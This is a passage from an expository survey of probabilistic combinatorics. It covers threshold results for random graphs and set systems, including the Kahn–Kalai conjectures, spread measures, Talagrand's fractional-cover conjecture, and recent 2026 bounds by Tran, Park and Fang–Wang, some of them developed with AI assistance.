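Montgomery had proved more in *Spanning trees in random graphs* (2018), by a much longer argument. He showed that for some constant C depending on Δ, a random graph of density C(log n)/n almost surely contains every n-vertex tree of maximum degree at most Δ at the same time. The spread calculation handles only one given tree. Summing the failure probabilities over all trees does not prove Montgomery's result, because the number of trees grows exponentially in n. Each failure probability would have to be exponentially small, and Bell's theorem guarantees that only at constant density. A sharper theorem about single trees would not help, since at density C(log n)/n a given vertex is isolated with probability about n^(−C), and the graph then contains none of the trees.

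Neither result gives the exact constant. *Universality in random graphs via optimal linking systems* (2026) credits Hefetz, Krivelevich and Szabó with a sharp threshold at (log n)/n for bounded-degree trees that contain a path of length proportional to n whose inner vertices have no neighbours outside the path. *Spanning trees of bounded degree in random geometric graphs* (2025) says that a sharp threshold for containing all bounded-degree trees at once is conjectured but not confirmed in the random graph G(n,p). The same paper proves a sharp threshold for graphs made by joining random points in space that are close together.

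### Latin squares and triple systems

A Latin square is an n-by-n table filled with n symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and every column. Suppose each combination of a row, a column and a symbol is permitted with probability p. A cell with no permitted symbol rules out a Latin square, and the expected number of such cells, about n²e^(−pn), drops to order 1 only near p = 2(log n)/n. Jain and Pham (2022), in *Optimal thresholds for Latin squares, Steiner triple systems, and edge colorings*, showed that the threshold for a Latin square to exist is of order (log n)/n. According to Kelly, Peter Keevash proved the same independently, and an existing reduction gave the threshold for Steiner triple systems, which is also of order (log n)/n. Earlier in 2022, two other groups had proved upper bounds of n^(−1+o(1)) and then (log n)²/n.

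All these proofs construct a distribution with small spread. The uniform distribution on Latin squares may have spread about e²/n, but nobody has proved this because, as with Steiner triple systems, accurate counts are lacking. The proofs instead use the output of a random construction, whose probabilities are easier to control. Such a construction makes many independent choices and then conditions on there being no conflicts between them. Kelly bounds the effect of this conditioning with a version of the Lovász local lemma, taken partly from Jain and Pham. If each choice affects few enough possible conflicts, conditioning raises the probability of an event that depends on s choices by at most a factor of C^s, where C is a constant. The spread therefore grows by only a constant factor.

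The method has so far given weaker results for larger blocks. The conjectured threshold for a system of q-point blocks on n points, with every pair of points in exactly one block, is of order n^(−(q−2))·log n. Michelle Delcourt, Kelly and Luke Postle proved that a density of n^(−(q−6)/2) is enough. For blocks of ten points, their bound is n^(−2), while the conjectured threshold is of order n^(−8)·log n. For blocks of six points or fewer, their bound is at least 1, so the result is trivial.

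The proof starts from a fixed template that can repair any leftover from an almost complete system. Any block that the template always used would appear with probability 1, so the distribution would not be spread. To avoid this, the proof replaces each block of the template with a randomly placed gadget that does the same job.

### The square of a Hamiltonian cycle

The square of a Hamiltonian cycle is a closed tour through all n vertices plus the edges joining vertices two steps apart. It has 2n edges, and the expected number of copies in a random graph is (n − 1)!·p^(2n)/2, which reaches 1 near p = √(e/n). The first upper bound on the threshold was n^(−1/2+o(1)), and a series of papers lowered it to (log n)⁴, then (log n)³ and then (log n)² times n^(−1/2). The fractional theorem of 2019 reduced this to (log n)/√n, because the uniform distribution on copies has spread about √(e/n). Kahn,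 Narayanan and Park removed the remaining logarithm in *The threshold for the square of a Hamilton cycle* (2020).

The spread condition depends on the largest value of P^(1/s) over all pieces of the structure, where P is the probability that a random copy contains a given piece with s edges. For the square of a Hamilton cycle, only large pieces come close to this maximum. A single edge gives about 4/n, a triangle of three consecutive vertices gives order n^(−2/3), ten consecutive vertices give order n^(−0.53), and only long stretches approach n^(−1/2). In a perfect matching, by contrast, a single edge already gives 1/n, the same order as the whole matching, and single missing edges cause the logarithm in the threshold.

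Kahn and colleagues use this to finish in two rounds. Consider the copies that share exactly i edges with a fixed copy S. If the shared edges form c connected parts, a random copy contains them with probability of order n^(−(i+c)/2), up to a constant to the power i, so every separate part costs an extra factor of n^(−1/2). There are at most C(4n, c) ways to choose where the parts begin, up to a similar constant. The product of C(4n, c) and n^(−c/2) is at most

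(4e√n/c)^c ≤ e^(4√n)

for every c. When i is at least 4√n, this is only another constant to the power i. The chance of sharing i edges is then at most a constant to the power i times n^(−i/2), which is small enough for one round of density of order 1/√n to reduce the missing part of a typical copy from 2n edges to 4√n. The general argument removes only a constant fraction in each round.

The second round has density C/√n and uses the second-moment method on the small missing parts. The ratio of the variance to the squared mean is at most of order 1/C, so a large enough C makes the probability of failure as small as desired. A standard result on sharp thresholds then shows that this probability tends to 0. Kahn and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is √(e/n), up to a factor tending to 1.

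Triangle factors lie between these two cases. A given triangle belongs to a random factor with probability about 2/n², which is of order n^(−2/3) per edge, the same as for the whole factor. Since a single triangle is already the worst case, the threshold should keep some logarithmic factor. Every vertex must lie in a triangle, so the expected number of triangles at a vertex, n²p³/2, must reach log n, which explains the factor (log n)^(1/3).

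### When the bound is empty

For the property of containing a fixed set R, p_c = q = 2^(−1/|R|), which is at least 1/2. The lower bound q is exact here, but the upper bound 4.5·q·log₂(2ℓ) is above 2, which adds nothing to the fact that p_c < 1. Christopherson and Baretz (2024), in *When do the Kahn-Kalai bounds provide nontrivial information?*, asked in general when the upper bound is below 1.

For a cover by d non-empty sets, the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in the cover is at most dp, so q is at least 1/(2d). The bound 4.5·q·log₂(2ℓ) can be below 1 only if every cover has more than 2.25·log₂(2ℓ) sets. For minimal members of a million elements, every cover must have at least 48 sets, and q must be below about 0.011. Christopherson and Baretz deduce that as ℓ grows, the minimal members must spread out for the bound to stay below 1. If all but t of them share an element x, then {x} and the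 t exceptions form a cover of t + 1 sets, and for fixed t the bound exceeds 1 once ℓ is large enough.

The theorem is therefore useful for a property with very large minimal members only if the expectation threshold is very low. For the property "at least 50 of 100 elements", q is at least 0.26 and the bound is at least 7.7. Kahn and Kalai's example, with 62,500 blocks of 16 elements, has a threshold of 0.51, but the bound is at least 2.3.

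Christopherson and Baretz also give connectedness as a case where the bound works well, with the gap between q and the upper bound shrinking to 0 as n grows. Their argument wrongly assumes that every cover needs n^(n−2) sets, one for each tree on all the vertices, but the n − 1 edges at a single vertex form a cover. Their conclusion is still correct, because a path through all the vertices is a tree with Δ = 2. The calculation for trees therefore gives q < 2e²/n, and 4.5·q·log₂(2ℓ) tends to 0. For n = 1000 the bound is about 0.73, while the true threshold is near 0.007.

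## The version for graphs that counts only subgraph copies

Kahn and Kalai's second conjecture is about the density at which the random graph G(n,p) contains a copy of a given graph H, which may grow with n.

### One count for each subgraph

Write N_J(G) for the number of copies of a graph J in a graph G, e(J) for the number of edges of J, and K_n for the complete graph on n vertices. A graph that contains H also contains every subgraph J of H, so the copies of J in K_n form a cover of the property. The cost of this cover at density p is

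N_J(K_n)·p^(e(J)),

which is the expected number of copies of J in G(n,p). The *subgraph expectation threshold* p_E(H) is the smallest p at which this number is at least 1/2 for every subgraph J of H that has an edge. Solving for p gives the explicit formula in *A reformulation of the discrete Convexity Conjecture via k-thresholds* (2026): p_E(H) is the largest value of (1/(2·N_J(K_n)))^(1/e(J)) over all such J. Kahn and Kalai conjectured that there is a constant K, the same for all n and H, such that

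p_c(H) ≤ K·p_E(H)·log e(H).

Their own version has the number of vertices inside the logarithm, but this changes only the constant.

Since p_E uses only some of the possible covers, p_E(H) ≤ q ≤ q_f ≤ p_c(H). Park and Pham's theorem gets within a logarithmic factor of the threshold using a cover that may mix sets of many shapes. If the second conjecture is true, the copies of a single subgraph of H are enough to get this close. Finding p_E only requires checking a finite list of subgraph counts, which has 42 entries for a Hamiltonian cycle on ten vertices.

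For a Hamiltonian cycle on n vertices, one can find the order of p_E by hand. K_n contains (n − 1)!/2 such cycles, so p_E is at least about e/n. Any other subgraph consists of c separate paths with k edges and k + c vertices in total. Such a collection has at most 2^c·c! symmetries, which is at most n^c because c is at most n/2. K_n therefore contains at least

n(n − 1)⋯(n − k − c + 1)/n^c ≥ (n/e)^(k+c)/n^c ≥ (n/e²)^k

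copies of it, where the last step uses c ≤ k. At p = e²/n every expected count is at least 1, so p_E lies between about e/n and e²/n. For n = 1000 that is between 0.0027 and 0.0074.

The true threshold is higher because every vertex needs two neighbours. Park describes a theorem that if one adds random edges one at a time, the edge that gives the last vertex its second neighbour almost surely completes a Hamiltonian cycle. For n = 1000 this puts the threshold near 0.0096. For trees of bounded degree, p_E is also of order 1/n, so *Large-scale structures in random graphs* (2017) lists Kahn's conjecture about trees as a special case of this one.

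### From expected counts to copies inside H

A graph that contains a Hamiltonian cycle has at least n edges, but the definition of p_E uses only the fact that it has at least one edge. Mossel, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2022), in *On the Second Kahn–Kalai Conjecture*, used the stronger fact. Let N_J(H) be the number of copies of a subgraph J in H. If G(n,p) contains H, it contains at least N_J(H) copies of J, so by Markov's inequality the probability that G(n,p) contains H is at most the expected number of copies of J divided by N_J(H). Their modified threshold is the smallest p at which, for every subgraph J of H, the expected number of copies of J is at least N_J(H)/2. They proved that p_c(H) exceeds this threshold by at most a factor of order log e(H).

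The modified threshold equals q_f. Giving each copy of J the weight 1/N_J(H) makes a weighted cover, because each copy of H then contains a total weight of exactly 1. No weighted cover has a lower cost than the best cover of this kind. Averaging a cover over all relabellings of the vertices leaves its cost unchanged and gives all copies of the same J the same weight. The conditions on the weights then reduce to a single inequality, and a linear program with one inequality has an optimal solution that uses only one type of J.

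The proof by Mossel and colleagues relies on a simple identity. If one picks a copy of H in K_n uniformly at random, the probability that it contains a fixed copy of J is

N_J(H)/N_J(K_n).

By symmetry, one can instead fix the copy of H and pick the copy of J at random. Of the N_J(K_n) copies of J in K_n, N_J(H) lie inside H, so the probability is N_J(H)/N_J(K_n). For example, a Hamiltonian cycle contains n paths with two edges and K_n contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2, so a random Hamiltonian cycle contains a given two-edge path with probability 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)). By the definition of the modified threshold, the ratio is at most 2·q_f^(e(J)). The uniform distribution on copies of H is therefore 2q_f-spread, and the fractional theorem applies.

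This leaves the question of whether the factor N_J(H) can make q_f much larger than p_E. Let p₁ be the smallest density at which every subgraph of H has an expected count of at least 1, instead of 1/2. It lies between p_E and 2p_E. Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2025), in *On the "Second" Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, conjectured that for some constant C, every H and every subgraph J of H satisfy

N_J(H) ≤ N_J(K_n)·(C·p₁)^(e(J)).

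In words, H never contains more copies of J than a random graph of density C·p₁ contains on average. By the identity, this is equivalent to the uniform distribution on copies of H being C·p₁-spread, which would imply the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture. The new conjecture concerns only the number of copies of one graph inside another.

### Overlapping copies

Copies of J that share no edges cannot violate the inequality. Suppose H contains b of them. Their union is a subgraph of H, so its expected count at density p₁ is at least 1. If M is the expected number of copies of J at that density, the expected count of the union is at most M^b/b!, which is at most (eM/b)^b. Hence b ≤ eM. A violation would need many copies of J that share edges, inside a subgraph of H whose expected count at that density is still at least 1.

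Overlaps between triangles in a sparse H are easy to control. Suppose p₁ is below n^(−2/3), take one triangle in H, and add other triangles that share an edge with it, each bringing at least one new edge. The expected count of a single triangle is below n³p₁³, which is less than n. Each added triangle brings either a new vertex and at least two new edges, or no new vertex and at least one new edge, so it lowers the bound on the expected count by a factor of more than n^(1/3). Three added triangles would bring the bound below 1, which is impossible for a subgraph of H, so at most two can be added. The triangles that share an edge with the first one therefore lie on at most five vertices, and there are at most 10 of them, including the first. A largest collection of edge-disjoint triangles in H has at most eM members, and every triangle in H shares an edge with one of them. So H has at most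 10eM triangles, or about 27M, the average number in a random graph of density about 3p₁.

The argument works for complete graphs of any size when H is sparse enough, and a different one covers denser H. In a second paper, *On the "Second" Kahn-Kalai Conjecture: Cliques, Cycles, and Trees*, Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2025) proved their counting conjecture for any H when J is a complete graph, a cycle or a forest of bounded degree. Paths were already difficult. They wrote of the conjecture that, somewhat contrary to their initial opinion, they "now tend to think it is true".

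The first of the two papers proves a weaker bound for arbitrary J. Dubroff and colleagues build J up in stages, each of which attaches a set of new vertices to the earlier ones, and bound the number of ways to carry out each stage inside H. They lose one factor of log n by assuming the worst case at every stage and another in limiting the symmetries of the pieces. So q_f is at most of order p_E(H)·log² n, and p_c(H) is at most of order p_E(H)·log³ n. When p_E(H) is below 1/(3n), neither factor appears and the conjecture holds.

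No published bound had come close to this one, even though it has three factors of log n instead of one. Peter Keevash and three coauthors had described the conjecture as "widely open" even with log n replaced by n^(o(1)), a factor that could be far larger than any power of log n.

### Tran's chain of cores

In September 2026, Tran reduced the general loss from log² n to a single logarithm. He proved that the uniform distribution on copies of H is C·p₁·log(2e(H))-spread, so p_c(H) is at most of order p_E(H)·log²(2e(H)). His proof decomposes H once, in a way that works for every J, whereas Dubroff and colleagues decomposed each J separately.

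Let a = 64e·p₁, which is about 174·p₁. For a subgraph F of H and a set A of edges of K_n, the score of A is the probability that a random copy of F contains A, divided by a^|A|. If no set has a score above 1, the distribution on copies of F is a-spread. Otherwise, we choose a set with the highest score. It is a copy of some subgraph of F, which Tran calls the *ratio-maximizing core* of F.

The core is small. Suppose F has r edges and its core has t. F contains at most (er/t)^t copies of the core, because that bounds the number of ways to choose t edges out of r. The core is also a subgraph of H, so by the definition of p₁, one divided by the number of its copies in K_n is at most p₁^t. By the identity, its score is therefore at most

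(er/t)^t·(p₁/a)^t = (r/(64t))^t.

Since the score is above 1, t is less than r/64.

The rest of F is spread once the position of the core is known. Let T be a copy of the core, and let U be a set of further edges. Given that a random copy of F contains T, the probability that it also contains U is

P(contains T and U)/P(contains T) = a^|U|·(score of T ∪ U)/(score of T).

No set has a higher score than T, so this is at most a^|U|.

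Starting with H, we take its core, then the core of that core, and so on until the remaining graph is a-spread. Each graph in the chain has less than 1/64 of the edges of the one before, so there are at most log e(H)/log 64 cores, or at most three if H has a million edges.

We run the chain backwards, choosing a random copy of the last core, then, among the copies of the previous graph that contain it, a random one, and so on up to H. By symmetry, this gives a uniformly random copy of H, divided into blocks of edges, each of which is a-spread given the blocks chosen before it. With three cores there are four blocks, so there are 4^|A| ways to assign the edges of a fixed set A to blocks. Each assignment has probability at most a^|A|, so the random copy contains A with probability at most (4a)^|A|. In general the 4 becomes the number of blocks, which is at most of order log(2e(H)).

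The sum over assignments may be very wasteful. If the counting conjecture of Dubroff and colleagues holds with a constant of at most 64e, no graph has a core, so the chain cannot begin.

Tran removed the logarithm for two classes of graphs by other means. The first class is graphs whose average degree is large enough compared with their maximum degree Δ. He bounds the number of copies of a connected J by choosing a place for one vertex and then following the edges of J, with at most Δ choices at each step. He gets two bounds, one by letting the first vertex go anywhere and the other by using the packing argument to place it near one of a limited number of disjoint copies. The better of the two gives a spread of C·Δ^(2/d)·p₁, where d is the largest average degree of any subgraph of H. In a regular graph every vertex has degree Δ, so d = Δ, and Δ^(2/Δ) is never more than 2.1. The second conjecture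 therefore holds for all regular graphs, with the same constant for every degree.

The second class is trees. In a tree d is below 2, so the factor above is larger than Δ. Tran instead adds up the contributions of all subtrees at once, shows that the largest terms control the sum, and bounds those terms with the packing argument. The earlier calculation for spanning trees gave a spread of e²Δ/n, and the new result improves on it only when Δ grows more slowly than log n. A single vertex of degree at least log n makes p_E of order Δ/n, because large stars are rare. Dubroff and colleagues asked for a bound on trees J of any degree inside an arbitrary H. That question is still open, since Tran's proof requires H to be a tree. Tran discloses that he used ChatGPT to explore ideas, search the literature and check arguments.

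### Absorbing the blocks

Tran's general bound contains two logarithms. The first comes from merging the blocks into one spread measure, and the second from applying the fractional theorem. He proposes to reduce these to a single logarithm by hiding the blocks one at a time in random noise.

Let B be an a-spread random set with at most r elements, and let R be an independent random set of density p. Tran's *coupling conjecture* is that for some constant C, whenever p ≥ C·a·log(2r), one can generate B ∪ R together with a random set of density p + C·a that contains it with probability at least 3/4. In other words, if R is dense enough, adding B to it is like raising its density by a small amount, of the same order as the spread of B.

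In the block example, B has one random element from each of r blocks, and the noise R already has about C·log(2r) elements in each block, so one more element per block is hard to notice. Tran reports he has verified the conjecture for this example, for random spanning trees of any graph, and for uniformly random subsets of a fixed size, but he omits the proofs.

To apply the conjecture to H, we start with a random copy of H and independent noise of density of order a·log(2e(H)). The edges outside the first core form the first block. Given the position of the core, this block is a-spread, so the noise can absorb it if the density increases by C·a. This leaves a random copy of the core and slightly denser noise. Repeating the step for each successive block leaves only noise. There are at most order log(2e(H)) blocks, so the total density is still of order a·log(2e(H)), and a random graph of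 that density contains H with probability at least 3/4.

The failure probabilities of the steps add up, so each must be much smaller than 1/4. Tran shows that the conjecture implies a version with any failure probability δ, if p is at least of order a·log(2r/δ). Since the number of blocks is only logarithmic, making δ small enough changes the bound by at most a constant factor.

The coupling conjecture is unlikely to be easy to prove, because it would also imply the fractional theorem in one step, by taking B to be a random minimal member of the property. Tran cites a recent theorem by Li that two random sets of density a can always be arranged so that together they contain B. But the two sets may depend on each other, so their union can be very different from a random set of density 2a.

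### Small graphs that need a logarithm

Tran's sharp results leave out sparse graphs that are not trees and have a few vertices of very high degree. Dubroff (2026) constructed graphs of this kind in *Thresholds vs. Expectation Thresholds for Non-Spanning Graphs*, but for a different purpose. He wanted to know whether p_c could be much larger than q_f when H has far fewer than n/2 vertices. In every earlier example of such a gap, H had more than n/2 vertices.

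To build a graph H, we start with a random graph on t core vertices, each with four neighbours. For each pair of core vertices, we add a new vertex joined to both. With t = 100, H has 5,050 vertices and 10,100 edges. In the random graph G(n, p) with p = D/√n, two given vertices have no common neighbour with probability about e^(−D²). A set of t vertices can serve as the core only if each of its t(t − 1)/2 pairs has its own common neighbour, which gives a coupon collector problem with the pairs as coupons.

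The edges within the core limit the expected number of places for it to at most D^(2t), before considering common neighbours. For t = 100 and D = 1.5 this is about 10^35, while the chance that a given place has all the common neighbours it needs is about 10^(−239). A copy of H is therefore almost impossible. But if n is a billion, the expected number of copies of H at this density is about 10^1778.

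In general, H is unlikely to appear until D is of order √(log t). Dubroff proved that q_f is at most a constant times 1/√n, so the gap is at least of order √(log t), however small H is compared with n. He does not know whether a graph with at most n/2 vertices can have a gap as large as log t.

The second conjecture holds for these graphs, though Tran's theorems do not prove it. The core vertices have degree t + 3, but no subgraph has average degree above 4, so the factor Δ^(2/d) is about √t. A direct count proves the conjecture in this case. H has twice as many edges as vertices, and K_n contains at most n^v copies of a graph with v vertices, so p_E is at least about 1/√n, the same order as q_f.

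### The conjecture in autumn 2026

For general H, the second conjecture was still open when Tran's paper appeared, and his bound was one logarithm away from it. Kahn and Kalai had asked whether q is always within a constant factor of p_E, and Dubroff and colleagues conjectured the same for q_f, a formally stronger statement. A manuscript from OpenAI, dated 23 September 2026, is about how q compares with q_f. *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold* (2026) lists it under the title *Integral and fractional expectation thresholds are equivalent*. If q and q_f never differ by more than a constant factor, the two statements about p_E are equivalent. This would not settle the second conjecture, because p_E could still be much smaller than both q and q_f.

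## Whether fractional covers are ever much better than ordinary ones

Talagrand's 2010 conjecture about weighted and ordinary covers is that there is a constant L such that every increasing property F on every finite set X satisfies

q_f(F) ≤ L·q(F).

Equivalently, if F has a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at some density p, it has an ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at density p/L. After 2019, only this statement was needed to deduce the Kahn–Kalai conjecture from the fractional theorem, because it would turn p_c ≤ K·q_f·log ℓ into p_c ≤ KL·q·log ℓ.

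Park and Pham proved their theorem without settling this question. The theorem gives q_f ≤ p_c ≤ K·q·log ℓ, so q_f is larger than q by at most a factor of order log ℓ.

### Small sets are the difficulty

In general covering problems, allowing fractional weights can reduce the total by a factor as large as the logarithm of the number of things to cover. Talagrand's conjecture has a better chance of holding because it allows the ordinary cover a lower density. Dividing the density by L divides the contribution of a k-element set by L^k, so large sets contribute almost nothing, while the contribution of a single element falls only by a factor of L.

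If only single elements have weight, a short argument proves the conjecture. Suppose the cost at density p is at most 1/2, so the total weight is at most 1/(2p). List the elements from heaviest to lightest and let M be 1/p, rounded up. Then every member I of F contains, for some k, at least k of the first kM elements. Otherwise, for every k, the k-th element of I on the list would come after position kM, so it would weigh no more than the average of the M elements in positions (k − 1)M + 1 to kM. Summing over k, the weight of I would be at most 1/(2pM), which is at most 1/2, but a weighted cover gives I weight at least 1.

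The k-element subsets of the first kM elements, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, therefore form an ordinary cover. There are at most (eM)^k of them for each k, and M is at most 2/p. At density p/(8e), a random set contains at most 4^(−k) of them on average, and the sum over k is at most 1/3. So L = 8e, or about 22, is enough.

Talagrand had proved the single-element case himself, and he proposed two harder test cases. In one, X is the set of edges of the complete graph K_n, and all copies of a smaller complete graph have the same weight. For triangles with n = 1000 and p = 0.01, a random graph contains about 166 copies on average. Giving every triangle weight 1/333 therefore produces a weighted cover for the property "contains at least 333 triangles", with cost just under 1/2. An ordinary cover has to list low-cost structures such that every graph with at least 333 triangles contains one of them.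 The list has to handle both graphs with 333 triangles, no two of which share an edge, and graphs with 364 triangles packed into a complete graph on 14 vertices, which has only 91 edges. Bobby DeMarco and Jeff Kahn settled this test case in 2015.

In the other test case, only pairs of elements have weight. Keith Frankston, Kahn and Park settled it in *On a problem of M. Talagrand*. Fischer and Person surveyed what was known and added further cases in *Some results on fractional vs. expectation thresholds* (2025).

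### Random sets that hold most of a member

A stronger tool came from Talagrand's question about the largest of many random sums, which Park and Pham had answered shortly before they proved the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. Each member I of F gets one unit of weight, spread over its elements in any way, and the spread may differ from member to member. For a random set Y, the share of I that Y holds is the total weight of the elements of I that lie in Y. Each share is a sum of independent terms, in which each element of I contributes its weight if it lies in Y and zero otherwise. The random variables that record whether each element lies in Y are called selectors, and the collection of all these sums is a *selector process*.

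Park and Pham's selector theorem says that if F has no ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at density q, then a random set whose density is a constant multiple of q has a good chance of containing a fixed share of some member of F. Pham (2024), in *A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture*, quantified how the density depends on the share. For such an F and any whole number s with 16sq ≤ 1, a random set of density 16sq contains a share of at least 1 − 2^(−s) of some member with probability at least 1/3.

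In the block example, q is about 1/m for blocks of m elements. We give the elements of each minimal member equal weight. A random set of density D/m meets about a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of the blocks. Meeting a fraction 1 − 2^(−s) of them requires D to be about 0.69s, so the density must grow in proportion to s, as in Pham's theorem.

The Kahn–Kalai bound is a special case. Suppose the elements of each minimal member I have equal weight, and s is large enough that 2^s > ℓ. A set that misses an element of I contains at most a 1 − 1/ℓ share of I's weight, which is less than 1 − 2^(−s). The random set must therefore contain all of some minimal member, at a density of about 16q·log₂(2ℓ).

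In *Note on a conjecture of Talagrand*, Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2024) noticed that selector processes are also relevant to q_f. Suppose F has a weighted cover g with ∑_S g(S)p^|S| ≤ 1/2 and weight only on sets of at most r elements.

1. For each member I, let every set S inside I pass its weight g(S) to each of its elements. Scale the result so that the elements of I have total weight 1.
2. Draw a random set Y of density p/8. Add up |S|·g(S) over all the sets S that lie inside Y. The average of this sum is at most 1/8, because |S| ≤ 2^|S| and (p/4)^|S| is at most p^|S|/4. By Markov's inequality, the sum is below 1/2 with probability at least 3/4.
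3. In that event, more than half of the weight passed on inside any I comes from sets S that Y does not contain. Y misses at least one of the r or fewer elements of each such S, so Y misses more than a share 1/(2r) of every I.
4. If F had no ordinary cover of cost 1/2 or less at a suitable q, Pham's theorem would contradict this. Taking s to be log₂(2r), rounded up, and 16sq = p/8 gives q = p/(128s).

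For pairs, s is 2, and the conjecture holds with L = 256. For sets of at most r elements, the loss is of order log(2r). Dubroff and colleagues used an earlier quantitative version of the selector theorem and got a loss that was a power of r.

To reach arbitrary covers one has to deal with the large sets, and Fischer and Person supplied a reduction by random sampling. Write N for the number of elements of X. At a quarter of the density, a set with more than log₂ N elements costs at least N² times less. If one picks each large set at random with probability roughly N times its weight, the picks very probably cover every member that gets half its weight from large sets. Picking costs a factor of order N, which the lower density more than repays. The other members get at least half their weight from sets of at most log₂ N elements, so Pham's theorem applies to them with r = log₂ N. The result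 is

q_f ≤ C·q·log log N.

For a million elements, only sets of up to 20 elements need Pham's theorem.

### Park's bound without the size of the ground set

In September 2026, Park (2026), in *A dimension-free comparison between expectation thresholds and fractional expectation thresholds*, removed N from this bound and replaced it with the density:

q_f ≤ K·q·log log(1/q),

with the double logarithm replaced by 1 where it is smaller. The change to the argument is in the third step above. The old proof asks which sets S lie entirely inside Y. Park asks which sets Y *nearly* contains, meaning that it misses less than a fraction 2/2^s of their elements. Y then misses a fraction of at least 2/2^s of every other set, however large it is, so the limit r on the size is no longer needed.

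Y nearly contains more sets than it contains, and the proof has to pay for them. If Y has density ρ, it nearly contains a given k-element set with probability at most

2^k·ρ^(k(1 − 2/2^s)).

The exponent makes the bound weaker than full containment would, by a factor of ρ^(−2k/2^s). This factor is at most 2^k when 2^s is at least 2·log₂(1/ρ), so s only needs to be about log₂ log₂(1/p). With Park's constants, a property with a weighted cover at p = 0.001 has an ordinary cover at p/2560, whatever the size of the ground set.

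The new bound implies the old one, up to the constant. If p is at most 1/(2N), the N singletons form an ordinary cover, and the sum of p^|S| over its sets S is Np, which is at most 1/2. Otherwise, 1/p is less than 2N.

### Cores worth buying

A few days later, on 25 September, Xuan Fang and Tianyu Wang released *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold*. They proved

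q_f ≤ 64·log₂*(N + 2)·q,

where log₂* x, the iterated logarithm, counts how many times one has to take log₂, starting from x, to reach 1 or less. It equals 5 for every number from 65,537 up to 2^65536, which has 19,729 digits.

The proof builds the ordinary cover one set at a time, starting with the sets that most reduce the minimum cost of a weighted cover. Let H be the family of minimal members not yet covered. Fix two densities r < s and let h = s − r. Let λ be a minimum-cost weighted cover of H at density r, with cost Z, and let η be a weighted cover of H with cost B < 1 at density s. Weighted covers assign weight only to non-empty sets.

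The product of two weighted covers λ and η gives the union S ∪ T the weight λ(S)·η(T), for every pair of sets S and T. The union lies inside a member I exactly when S and T both do, so the total weight inside I is the product of the totals for λ and η. Both totals are at least 1, so the product is also a weighted cover.

At density r the product has cost Σ λ(S)·η(T)·r^|S ∪ T|. If S and T never overlapped, this would equal Z times the cost of η, which is less than Z. That is impossible, because λ has the minimum cost, Z, of any cover. So the sets of λ and η must overlap a great deal, which can only happen if much of the cost of λ comes from sets with common elements.

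**Finding the core.** For a non-empty set U, let A(U) be the part of λ's cost at density r that comes from sets containing U. Let R be the largest value of A(U)/h^|U|. To bring A(U) into the cost of the product, expand the effect of an overlap:

r^(−|S ∩ T|) = Σ ((1 − r)/r)^|U|,

where the sum runs over all U inside S ∩ T. The empty set contributes Z times the cost of η at r. For the other terms, A(U) is at most R·h^|U|, and summing over the subsets U of T gives at most R·(s^|T| − r^|T|) once the factor r^|T| is included. Writing B_r for the cost of η at density r, we get

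Z ≤ cost of the product ≤ Z·B_r + R·(B − B_r).

Since B is below 1, it follows that R ≥ Z/B. The set U that attains R therefore satisfies

h^|U| ≤ B·A(U)/Z.

This U is the core. Its cost in an ordinary cover at density h is at most B times the fraction of λ's cost that it accounts for. Tran had also used a set that maximises a ratio of this kind, but to decompose a graph rather than to build a cover.

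**Buying it.** Put U into the ordinary cover and remove from H every member that contains U. No remaining member contains a set that includes U, so λ can drop those sets, and the cost falls to at most Z − A(U). Then find the cheapest weighted cover of what is left and repeat. The cover η still works throughout. If a purchase lowers Z by a fraction x, it costs at most Bx, which is at most B·log(1/(1 − x)). These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total reduction. Bringing the cost from Z down to ε therefore takes at most

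B·(1 + log(Z/ε)),

where the 1 allows for the last purchase.

**The rounds.** Suppose H has a weighted cover of cost z at density s, and we may spend β on cores. Then B and Z are both at most z, and the formula shows that the cost at density r falls to at most

z·exp(1 − β/z).

The cheaper the weighted cover already is, the further the same budget goes. Begin with a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at density p. At p/32 it costs at most 1/64, since all its sets are non-empty. Fang and Wang halve the budget in each round:

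| Round | Budget for cores | Weighted cost before | Weighted cost after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.016 | 0.00078 |
| 2 | 1/32 | 0.00078 | 7.6 × 10^(−21) |
| 3 | 1/64 | 7.6 × 10^(−21) | about 10^(−9 × 10^17) |

After d = log₂*(N + 2) rounds, the cost is at most 1/(32(N + 2)). If each round lowers the density by h = p/(64d), the density is still p/64 at the end, and the total cost of the cores is less than 1/8.

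**The final rounding.** Let λ now be a minimum-cost weighted cover of the remaining members, and let a = (N + 2)·log 2. Choose each set S independently with probability 1 − exp(−a·λ(S)). The chosen sets fail to cover a given member with probability at most e^(−a) = 2^(−N−2). There are at most 2^N members, so some member is left uncovered with probability at most 1/4. The expected cost of the chosen sets is at most a/(32(N + 2)), or about 0.022, so by Markov's inequality their cost exceeds 1/4 with probability below 0.09. Some choice of sets therefore covers all the remaining members at a cost of at most 1/4. Adding the cores gives an ordinary cover at density h of cost below 3/8, which proves the theorem.

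The iterated logarithm in the result is the number of rounds. The rounds divide the interval of densities from p/64 to p/32 among themselves, so each of d rounds gets a subinterval of length p/(64d). The table shows that two rounds are enough for any ground set of up to about 4 × 10^18 elements, which gives q_f ≤ 128q. Two refinements replace N with something smaller. One gives the bound 9·log₂*(ℓ)·q, because a minimal member with ℓ elements contains fewer than 2^ℓ of the relevant sets. The factor is 36 for ℓ between 17 and 65,536, and 45 for larger ℓ up to 2^65536. The other refinement uses the VC-dimension of the minimal members. *Thresholds and spread in set systems of bounded VC-dimension* (2026) also studies this setting.

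Fang and Wang report that the AI model GPT-6 developed the main proof under their guidance and that they checked it. They had suggested pushing the sunflower argument of Alweiss and colleagues further, and Fang had proposed several ways of choosing the core, one of which GPT-6 improved. GPT-6 produced the two refinements on its own, and Fang and Wang rewrote them for human readers.

### The proof that OpenAI released

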